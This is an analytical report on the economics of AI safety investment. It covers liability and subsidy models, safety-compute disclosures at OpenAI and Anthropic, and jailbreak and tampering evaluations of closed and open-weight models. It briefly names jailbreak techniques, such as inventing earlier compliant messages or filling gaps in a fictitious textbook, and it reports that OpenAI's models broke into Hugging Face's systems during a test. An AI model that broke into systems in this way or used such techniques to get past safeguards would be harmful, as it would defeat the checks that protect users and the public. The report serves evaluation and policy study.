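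Competition between adapters, by contrast, generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A safer chatbot lowers an adapter's costs and helps it take customers from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. But more competitors also mean less profit for each, so each is willing to spend less. Base developers in an industry can therefore invest less in safety than would maximise its profit, even while its adapters invest more.

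### Audits, fines and subsidies

Tsoy finds that a minimum standard for either the base developer or the adapters never reduces the total amount of safety data. But a moderate standard may not increase it. If an audit forced the base developer to raise its contribution from 4,000 to 8,000, each adapter would cut its own purchases from 6,000 to 2,000, and the total would remain at the adapters' target of 10,000. The rule would save the industry money, but the product would be safer only if the base developer had to supply more than that target.

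A floor for adapters works much the same way. A requirement of 9,000 examples would change nothing, but one of 12,000 would lead each adapter to buy 8,000 instead of 6,000. The base developer would not reduce its contribution. A very strict rule could still deter adapters from using the model or drive the base developer out of the market.

Fines for accidents make safety data more valuable. The formula for K contains the ratio b/λ, so doubling the cost of preventable accidents raises the target as much as halving the price of data. Fines need no public money, but they reduce the firms' profits and could slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both safety and profits but have to be funded.

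The best recipient of a subsidy depends on who is investing. If adapters are buying safety data, a subsidy to them raises the total amount. If they buy none because the base developer supplies enough, only a subsidy to the base developer will help. Tsoy suggests that such a subsidy could also solve the problem of separate negotiations, and that a tax on the industry could cover part of the cost.

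Tsoy finds that a law moving part of the adapters' existing liability to the base developer, without increasing the total, would not change safety investment or profits, because the base developer would recover the cost through higher fees. Additional liability can increase investment if better training can prevent most of the accidents it covers. Otherwise, it may reduce investment by making the whole business less profitable.

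All these results assume perfect enforcement. An auditor who could not distinguish robust safeguards from superficial ones would not produce them.

### Why only one analysis predicts backfiring

The two analyses differ over what an adapter does when the base developer cuts its contribution. In the game by Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated adapter adds the same 0.25 as before, so the product becomes less safe and the base developer loses revenue. The base developer invests to avoid that loss, and a floor for the adapter removes this incentive. In Tsoy's market, the adapter replaces whatever the base developer withdrew, so a floor below the adapter's target gives the base developer no protection that it didn't already have.

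This difference comes mainly from the assumed costs. Laufer and colleagues assume that each step towards safety costs more than the last and earns the same reward, while Tsoy assumes that each example costs the same and prevents fewer accidents than the one before. The timing of the negotiations also matters. Tsoy's adapters negotiate their fees after the base developer has invested, so they can pay less for a model that needs more work. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the firms agree on the split before the base developer decides how much to spend.

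Tsoy's description of costs seems closer to ordinary fine-tuning, where a developer buys data by the example and gets diminishing returns. But a small adapter usually pays a published price and cannot demand a discount when its supplier neglects safety. That arrangement is more like the fixed split in the game. Neither analysis uses data on real firms, and Laufer stresses that the game does not measure the effects of any existing law. A useful test would be whether base developers reduce their safety work after a rule for adapters takes effect.

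Both analyses also assume that an adapter can only make a model safer. Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals, so a real base developer might have more reason to build safeguards that survive it.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic harm. In the formulas, accidents rise in proportion to use and become rarer as training data grows, and adapters bear the losses. A biological attack would fit none of these assumptions, so Tsoy's results on fines and subsidies shouldn't guide policy on such attacks.

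The game by Laufer and colleagues assumes that customers pay for safety, though it does not explicitly exclude catastrophes. The clinic that buys the note-taking software has little reason to pay extra for protection against bioweapons. If neither firm would provide that protection voluntarily, the unregulated level is zero and no floor can be below it, so backfiring is impossible by definition. This suggests, though Laufer and colleagues do not say so, that weak rules are most likely to backfire for ordinary product safety, where firms already do some safety work voluntarily.

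### When the weights are free

An open-weight release removes the access fee, which is the base developer's reward for safety in Tsoy's market. According to Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, a base developer that releases everything gives up its share of the adapter's revenue and keeps only indirect benefits, such as a better reputation. They study performance rather than safety, so applying their idea to safety is an inference.

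Suppose the adapter keeps all the revenue in the two-firm game, and the base developer gains a reputational benefit worth a tenth of that revenue. The base developer would then contribute 0.05 instead of 0.25, while the adapter would add 0.5 instead of 0.25. Final safety would rise from 0.5 to 0.55, but the base developer would contribute four-fifths less. That loss would matter most for data filtering and other safeguards that only the base developer can provide.

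Tsoy's formulas lead to the same conclusion. Without a fee, the base developer has no financial reason to collect safety data beyond the minimum. Adapters that used to buy 6,000 examples would have to buy nearly all 10,000 themselves. If the base developer had been supplying the equivalent of 20,000, the total would fall by half. Tsoy briefly considers adapters that use open-weight models and also concludes that total investment would generally be lower.

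Rules for adapters would probably have less influence on the base developer too. A weak floor could hardly backfire, because the base developer would have little safety work left to withdraw. A strict floor would give it little reason to help, since it wouldn't share in the revenue it helped protect. In the game with rented access, the two firms can meet a floor of up to 2 before the product becomes unprofitable, but with free weights and no reputational benefit, the adapter can meet a floor of only up to 1.

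Liability might affect an open-weight developer more than one that charges for access. A developer that charges no fees cannot pass the cost on to adapters, so it would have to reduce the risk, accept the loss or stop releasing its weights. Under the break-even rule, a partial subsidy would be less effective than liability for a developer that bears little of the harm.

Developers who want to protect their reputations may also choose superficial safeguards. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, assumes that skilled adversaries can strip the default safeguards from open weights, but that these still deter opportunistic misuse. If so, a cheap safeguard could prevent many of the incidents that damage a developer's reputation without stopping capable attackers. Casper and colleagues similarly describe private incentives to develop robust safeguards for leading open-weight models as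 "currently limited".

Free and paid models differ less sharply in practice. A developer can publish its weights and still charge for a hosted version, which would preserve some of the reward for safety. Developers that release weights may also have had little fee income to lose. Qiu and colleagues find that a base developer increasingly prefers a closed release as its model's initial performance improves, because a strong model can earn enough from subscriptions and licences without help from adapters. This is another reason to account for revenue when comparing open and closed developers.

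## Measuring what developers spend on safety

If developers that bear little of the harm from their models have little reason to prevent it, their safety spending should be low. Testing this requires knowing what share of each developer's computing, money and staff goes to safety. Very few developers have published such a share, and the published figures measure different things.

### How to calculate a safety share

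Outsiders can rarely do the calculation because they don't have the data. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could do it for computing. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, including who started it and what data it used. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, sorts the jobs into categories and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor checks the result. Computing is a good place to start because it is hard to hide. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

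Even a company that logs its computing perfectly can choose among several accurate figures for the share that goes to safety. In an invented disclosure that Dean and Larsen use as an example, a company uses 64% of its computing for research that makes models more capable, 4% for guard models, and 4% for research that does little for capability. The rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the research that does little for capability is safety work, the company could say that safety gets 4% of its computing, 8% if it includes guard models, or nearly 6% if it counts only research computing.

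Work that makes a model both safer and more useful is harder to classify. The post-training that teaches an assistant to follow instructions often also teaches it to refuse harmful requests. If a developer uses 5% of its computing for pure safety work and 15% for mixed work, its safety share is either 5% or 20%, depending on whether the mixed work counts. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it improves capability at all. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count too much work as capability work than too little, since a company facing a limit on such work would be tempted to relabel it. Counting this way is sensible for enforcing a limit, but it understates the safety effort of a developer that builds safety into ordinary training.

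The margin of error is also large compared with safety spending. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit errors to about 6% when companies have a motive to cheat. That is accurate enough for their purpose of verifying a cut in capability research from 66% of computing to 20%. But if they mean six percentage points, the method could not reliably distinguish a developer that spends 2% on safety from one that spends 6%.

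Spending is a poor measure of protection. Anthropic's newer guard models withstand attacks better than its first ones and cost a small fraction as much to run, so if spending were the measure, the company's safety effort would appear to have fallen sharply.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. The company promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

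OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount of computing while the company was growing quickly. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's computing spending grows about threefold a year. If its computing capacity grew at the same rate, a fifth of its 2023 capacity would be less than 7% of the total after one year and less than 1% after three.

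In May 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received even the computing power it was promised. According to Quartz's summary of the reporting, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and its allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI had disbanded the team a week before that report, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

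Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike made a similar complaint publicly, in posts quoted by TheBlaze. He wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had "a lot more to do". daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarizes a later *New Yorker* investigation that put the team's share at 1–2%.

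The case also shows why headcount alone can mislead. A count of the team's researchers in early 2024 would have overstated what they could do without chips. The headcount soon fell too, and Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024.

In a post on X that same month, Altman restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing for safety efforts across the whole company. This version is much easier to meet, because refusal training and guard models might count towards it. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures showing that it met either version. Tech Brew reported that Altman later told the *New Yorker* the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". "Safety-adjacent" could cover almost any of the mixed work described above.

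In August 2026, OpenAI's new system for monitoring its riskiest work was reported to add about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The figure shows that OpenAI will accept a large safety cost in some circumstances, but not that it has kept its 2023 promise, because that 20% was a budget for research and this is a running cost on selected jobs. OpenAI introduced the system after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and said it would not bill customers for the monitoring.

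### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing during a single week, 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate excludes the computing that serves customers, so it probably leaves out the guard models that screen their requests.

Nobody outside the company can convert this percentage into dollars with much confidence. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World, and 6% of that is $584 million. But this total includes salaries, and the safety share of salaries may be different. A narrower estimate counts only computing and infrastructure. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's filing for a stock-market listing,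 reports that these took 48% of the $16.29 billion in revenue for the same six months, or about $7.8 billion. If between a third and two-thirds of that went to research, 6% of the research portion would be roughly $160 million to $310 million.

These totals don't separate safety from other work. Accounting rules require a public company to report how much it spends on research, but not what the research is for.

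It is also hard to tell from a percentage how safety work has changed over time. Josh You reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. At a constant 6%, safety spending would have grown from $26 million to about $2.4 billion a year. If it had grown only tenfold, to $260 million, the share would have dropped to 0.65%. Critics could then correctly report a collapse in the company's commitment, even though it was spending ten times as much on safety.

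### Proposals for a minimum budget

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. For Anthropic, a third would have been about $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026. If its 6% safety share applied to the whole research budget, Anthropic would have to multiply its safety spending by more than five to reach a third.

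The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes minimum shares of computing for customers and for safety research that outsiders can see. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses a mathematical model to ask where the extra safety computing should come from when a laboratory divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking chips from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking them from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability but makes customers wait longer for better models. Gan finds that customers are the better source if they stand to gain a lot when this period of rapid development ends. Otherwise, some of the chips should come from capability research too.

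When customers are the source and most of the safety work is done early, the chance of a catastrophe in the model falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so these results are illustrations of how the model behaves, not forecasts.

A developer that only publishes its weights has no chips serving customers that it could divert to safety, so any extra safety computing would have to come out of its research. A minimum share for safety would therefore slow it down more than it would slow a competitor with a large hosted service. Gan doesn't discuss this case.

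A developer could also meet a minimum share for safety spending by paying only for superficial safeguards. Gan finds that committing to a fixed share before anyone knows which safety techniques will work costs little, unless the safety work also advances capability.

### The same percentage at three developers

The testing of a guard model shows how differently one percentage can work out. Anthropic's outside testers, as described earlier, found one serious weakness in about 1,736 hours. Suppose that three developers each have a guard model of the same quality and spend their whole safety budget on testing it, at $100 an hour. If weaknesses turn up at a constant rate, the chance of finding at least one in t hours is

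1 − e^(−t/1736)

The large developer's research budget in the table is close to what Anthropic spent in six months. The other two budgets are invented.

| | Large developer | Small base developer | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | $10 billion | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 6% of the budget | $600 million | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| Testing this buys | 6 million hours | 600 hours | 60 hours |
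| Chance of finding a weakness | Almost certain | 29% | 3% |
| A third of the budget | $3.3 billion | $333,000 | $33,000 |
| Testing this buys | 33 million hours | 3,333 hours | 333 hours |
| Chance of finding a weakness | Almost certain | 85% | 17% |

If it spent 6%, the large developer could employ 3,000 full-time testers for a year, though it would probably run out of skilled people before money. Repeating Anthropic's test would take 0.002% of its research budget. The small base developer could afford about a third of the test, which would find nothing 71% of the time. The developer might then sincerely describe its guard model as robust. The adapter's test would be little more than a formality.

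Raising the share to a third would let the small base developer pay for an adequate test, but leave it nothing for building safeguards. The adapter still couldn't pay for one, because repeating Anthropic's test would cost more than the adapter's whole research budget.

### Inability or unwillingness to pay

Lack of money can't explain the 6% at Anthropic, which has about $131 billion on hand according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, but this duty doesn't specify how much to spend on safety. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing, and reads the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry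 does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says its figures would probably shift if developers coordinated on slowing down. Competition therefore seems to affect the share more than how much money Anthropic has.

A more charitable explanation is that safety research may be short of good projects or people rather than chips. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project that nine AI agents carried out for roughly $18,000 of computing. The agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. If much useful safety research is this cheap, a developer may be making a serious effort even if it devotes a low share of its computing to safety. But this is only one project, and Leike's team said it needed more chips than it got.

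For running costs, profit margins help to distinguish companies that are unable to pay for safeguards from those that are unwilling. The bank Barclays estimates that monitoring like OpenAI's would add $44 billion to the industry's computing costs in 2027, an increase of about 18%, according to Zhao, in *“AI安全”的市场意义*. It also puts some leading laboratories' gross margins on running models above 80%. A company with an 80% margin spends $20 to earn $100, so monitoring that adds 20% to its costs takes another $4, and if the company declines to pay that, it is unwilling. A host that spends $90 to earn $100 would pay another $18 and lose money, so it may be unable to pay. Companies that host open-weight models may well be in this second position, because anyone can offer the same model and undercut them.

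No small or open-weight developer appears to have published the share of its computing, money or staff that goes to safety, which is needed to make this distinction. If a technical report gives the number of refusal examples used in training, part of the spending can be estimated. At the prices worked out earlier, training on 10,000 examples would cost less than 0.1% of what it costs to train a small model from scratch, but that excludes the cost of the staff who wrote the examples and tested the result.

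A better test of whether small developers can't afford safeguards or are unwilling to pay for them would follow these developers through a change in their finances, such as a new round of investment. Developers that had lacked the money should soon buy the safeguards and tests they previously went without, while those that had been unwilling would spend the new money on other things. This test requires figures on safety spending from before and after the investment, and even Anthropic has published figures for only one week.

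## Comparing the safeguards that developers have adopted

Small and open-weight developers publish almost nothing about their safety budgets, but outsiders can test the models they release. If money determines who adopts robust safeguards, wealthy developers should have them whether or not they publish their weights. If openness matters more, wealthy open-weight developers should have safeguards much like those of poorer ones.

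### Wealthy developers of closed models

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared four companies' flagship closed models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. They collected 67 techniques for getting past safeguards, such as inventing earlier messages in which the model had complied, or asking it to fill the gaps in a fictitious textbook. They made 1,000 attacks by combining these techniques at random and another 500 by combining them with expert guidance. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, which ranged from biological weapons to computer intrusion.

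| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

All four companies are rich, keep these models' weights private and charge for access, so neither money nor openness can explain why two of them had weak safeguards. Nor can a lack of technique. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already run defences against all of them. It concludes that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." The best safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, which might be too much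 for a small company but not for Google.

xAI's progress between two versions of its model also suggests that it was able to do more. The expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the number stayed about the same or rose. A company that can close the gaps in biology presumably has the money and skill to work on explosives too. It may have given biology priority, or feared that stricter safeguards elsewhere would drive customers away. Conviction may also play a part, since xAI launched Grok as a chatbot that would answer questions others rejected. That explanation fits Google less well.

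The two stronger models are not completely secure. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attempts, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and they did not test attacks that adapt to the model's replies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on universal jailbreaks, Davies reported that testers eventually broke every system they tried, although the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Davies attributed such gains to engineering investment. Models' general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack, so a developer that can afford to train a more capable model does not automatically get better safeguards.

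Other testers have found similarly large differences. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* covers 15 models and reports that attacks spread over several messages succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1, the success rate was more than 54 percentage points higher than for single-message attacks. Three Amazon models were harder to attack over several messages than with a single one. Cisco sells security products and benefits from alarming results, but FAR.AI also found that large developers differ greatly.

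### Open and closed models on the same tests

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores on a Stanford University benchmark for one model from each of six companies, with 1 being the safest possible score. The models are older than those in FAR.AI's comparison, but two have open weights.

| Company and model | Weights | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests |
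|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Closed | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Closed | 0.40 | 0.92 |

On HarmBench, the closed models average 0.74 and the open ones 0.57. But the closed models range from 0.40 to 0.98, a spread more than three times the gap between the averages. Meta's open model scored as well as Google's closed one, and DeepSeek's scored better than xAI's, although DeepSeek has probably spent far less. Six models are too few for the averages to mean much, but these scores don't suggest that either wealth or private weights guarantees a good result.

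The six companies score almost the same on SimpleSafetyTests, which on its own would suggest that all of them had solved the problem. Neither test involves tampering, so both probably overstate how safe the open models are once people can modify them.

A much larger comparison found that open-weight models violated medical ethics far more often than closed ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 26 closed and 46 open-weight models as the controller of a simulated hospital robot. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another patient's medication. Another model judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The median violation rate was 23.7% for closed models and 72.8% for open-weight models.

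Much of this gap may come from differences other than openness. Among the open models, safety depended mainly on size and release date. The open group included models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters and some from early 2024, while most of the closed models were recent flagships or smaller versions of them. Companies rarely disclose their closed models' sizes, which makes it hard to compare open and closed models of equal size.

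The study also provides little evidence about developers with small budgets. Its general-purpose open models came from Meta, Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek, and at least the first four are among the world's richest technology companies. If their smallest models were the least safe, a shortage of money cannot be the reason. The safety tax is a more likely reason. In the measurements described earlier, it was much higher for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model than for the 8-billion-parameter version.

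Nakao and Takemoto included 14 medical models that adapters and other developers had fine-tuned from general ones. These were not significantly safer overall than the models they started from, which fits the expectation that an adapter's safeguards depend largely on its supplier. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly, which costs almost nothing, reduced violations only modestly among the least safe models.

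*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces an index that tests closed models through their developers' own services and open models on the testers' machines with no guard model. This is a sensible way to estimate what a motivated attacker could get from each, but the scores leave out any guard model that an open-weight developer has built. A lower score therefore does not show that the developer invested less in safety. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models also did worst on a new tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. That result would have the same limitation if the tracker's testers used a similar set-up.

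### What open-weight developers report

In the survey of technical reports mentioned earlier, Casper and colleagues examined the 2025 model with the most downloads, as of October that year, from each of ten organisations. They looked for five practices: safety-related selection of training data, tamper-resistant training, tampering tests, staged release, and ways to trace a model's origins.

Six of the ten organisations reported selecting data for safety: Alibaba, Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. The four that didn't were DeepSeek, LG AI Research, Z.ai and the university group GSAI-ML. This is some of the best evidence that cost shapes which safeguards developers adopt, because all six that reported it are very large and most of the other four have far less money.

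Several details weaken this pattern. LG AI Research belongs to one of South Korea's largest conglomerates. IBM devoted a section to the subject, while Google and Alibaba, which are richer, wrote no more than three sentences each. Some of the descriptions also concern filtering post-training data, which protects less against tampering than filtering data before pre-training. Among the image and video models, which form a separate group, the start-up Black Forest Labs mentioned selecting data for safety, while the much larger Tencent did not.

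Large companies may also report the same practices more fully. GSAI-ML, the only clearly small organisation on the list, reported none of the five practices. Cost could explain that, but so could the limited danger of an experimental model with 8 billion parameters.

None of the ten reported tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing methods. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests before release, for gpt-oss.

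### Tampering tests before release

OpenAI's tests were thorough by the standards of 2025. The company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, as a well-resourced attacker might. The fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk, and was at most slightly better at biology than other companies' existing open models.

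These tests estimated how dangerous the model could become, but did not make it harder to alter. OpenAI also tried data filtering, but according to Casper and colleagues, the filter it applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. OpenAI could afford both the tests and the filter, so the lack of a suitable technique explains the missing protection better than cost does. It also had more to lose than most open-weight developers, because an attack that used gpt-oss could damage its main business of selling access to closed models. That may be why it ran tests its competitors did not report.

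gpt-oss is no longer the only case. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, released two open-weight models called Inkling and Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study that looked for the worst the models could do, along with the company's internal tests. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, FAR.AI examined weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research checked for scheming and sabotage.

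Thinking Machines is much smaller than OpenAI, but it raised about $2 billion in 2025. Inkling therefore shows that a young open-weight developer can pay for serious testing, but not that a university group or a travel agency could. The company describes openness as part of its mission and says that releasing weights "indiscriminately" is not safe. Conviction seems to be a good explanation for the extra testing, since the company gives away the weights and has no obvious way to charge for that work.

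However, extensive testing did not lead to unusually strong protection, and both models performed much like other open-weight models in the internal tests. Thinking Machines says that reducing dangerous capabilities by selecting training data or by later training is still a research question. Like OpenAI, it could pay to measure the problem but did not claim to have a robust solution.

Both companies judged their releases partly by how much danger they would add to that posed by existing models. This is reasonable for a single decision, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is free to download. But the standard becomes easier to meet each time somebody releases a more capable model, so a careful developer's decision depends partly on what less careful developers have published. Thinking Machines tried to account for this by also asking whether Inkling's accessibility,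 or its ability to handle images and sound, would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

### Z.ai before and after GLM-5.2

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks. In the same evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported a more mixed result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the model's weights and gave it 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that required building working attacks on part of the Chrome browser, without describing a malicious purpose. The model never refused, even though each task could run to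 300 turns.

Z.ai had therefore done some refusal training, though one might conclude otherwise from SaferAI's result alone. The refusals depended on how a request sounded, and an attacker loses nothing by leaving out the malicious purpose. Nakao and Takemoto saw a similar weakness in their hospital simulation, where models refused plausible instructions less often than openly destructive ones.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models but fewer than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI ran the American models through cloud services with their guard models switched on, so the set-up may explain part of the gap between them and GLM-5.2. CAISI warns that Z.ai's own service might have given different results.

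Cost is a weak explanation for the gap in biology. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. Filtering 11 trillion tokens would cost about $195,000 at the prices worked out earlier, or 0.2% of that revenue, and a labelled collection of biology papers already exists. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its market value rose from $7 billion to about $65 billion by July. If Z.ai had lacked only money, it should have started to buy better safeguards. However, a higher share price doesn't in itself give a company cash to spend, and training for GLM-5.2 may have begun before the listing.

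Z.ai had a commercial reason not to remove hacking capability from GLM-5.2. Attackers and defenders both need to find software flaws, and Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether data filtering can separate the two uses. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, and a model that refused all such work would have been less useful to it. Z.ai's choice is therefore consistent with both the safety tax and the lack of a precise technique.

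In August 2026 Z.ai became more cautious with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, then delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because of the risk. Selected security partners got access first. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to refuse malicious tasks. They quoted the view that Chinese developers were becoming more sophisticated at managing the risks of open weights. A year earlier, none of the organisations in Casper and colleagues' survey, including Z.ai, had reported a staged release.

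Most of Z.ai's safeguards for GLM-5.3 were temporary. Once the company published the weights, its screening and monitoring could protect only its own service. Refusal training stayed with the downloaded model, but it was easy to get around. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a direct competitor, so a neutral test would be more persuasive. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's measures with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking.

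The change from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 offers a rough test of whether scrutiny or price drives a developer's choices. Robust safeguards did not become noticeably cheaper in the two months between the models, but Z.ai attracted much more attention after CAISI described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Z.ai then adopted measures that outsiders could see, but none that would hold up once people had the weights. The safety-usefulness tradeoff model predicts this result when the people applying pressure don't check for robustness. However, GLM-5.3 was also better at hacking than GLM-5.2, so Z.ai may have been reacting to the greater danger rather than to the scrutiny.

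Z.ai's public argument also suggests some conviction. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai thinks advanced cyber defence tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not only to customers chosen by a few closed companies. This argument suits Z.ai's business, so it is hard to tell whether the company believes it or is using it as marketing.

### Other open-weight developers

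Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, took fewer visible precautions with Kimi K3, a model that was better at hacking than GLM-5.2. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or carry out attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

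The British and American institutes published this result four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights. If they tested Kimi K3 on a hosted service, Moonshot could still have placed a guard model in front of it, so the usual difficulty of protecting downloadable weights would not explain why nothing blocked the attacks. Low exposure to harm, weak rules or a wish to attract security customers could each explain it, but Moonshot's behaviour alone is not enough to tell which.

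DeepSeek's safeguards have also been weak. Its R1 report mentioned none of the five practices in Casper and colleagues' survey. In 2026, UK AISI wrote that safeguards hardly impeded its evaluations of recent open-weight models, though DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused requests. These refusals suggest that DeepSeek did some refusal training. It could surely afford more, but may see little point in improving a safeguard that people can easily reverse.

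Among Chinese developers, Alibaba is the clearest test of the cost hypothesis because it has ample money. It said only briefly that it selected data for safety in its Qwen3 and Wan models, and it reported no tampering tests. It also publishes Qwen3Guard, a guard model for businesses that want to protect their own customers. These choices fit the exposure explanation, because Alibaba has paid for protection its customers value but reported little that would reduce harm to everyone else.

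Meta could also afford safeguards as strong as OpenAI's, yet Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.66 on HarmBench, compared with 0.98 for GPT-5. Google's closed model scored about the same as Meta's, so the two companies' priorities are a simpler explanation for both scores than Meta's inability to control downloaded copies of its open model.

In 2026 the French company Mistral released a small guard model, Shieldstral, which it says matches models seven times its size. A cheaper guard model should appeal to businesses with small budgets, so cost may well have shaped this product. But Shieldstral reveals little about Mistral's main models or how they would withstand tampering. A developer that releases its guard model's weights may also do so simply out of a commitment to openness.

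National rules could explain why several Chinese developers leave the same gaps in their safeguards. The Next Web cites Stanford researcher Graham Webster, who notes that China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic hacking or biological misuse. A Chinese developer that must pay for political safeguards may give other safeguards less attention. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused fewer biology questions than American models, which is consistent with this explanation.

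Regulation alone cannot explain the differences between developers' safeguards. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai work under the same Chinese laws but reported different practices, and Z.ai changed its approach within two months without any obvious change in the law. Google and Anthropic are both subject to American law, but Google's safeguards were weaker. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly covered only certain closed models in mid-2026, yet Thinking Machines tested its open models extensively.

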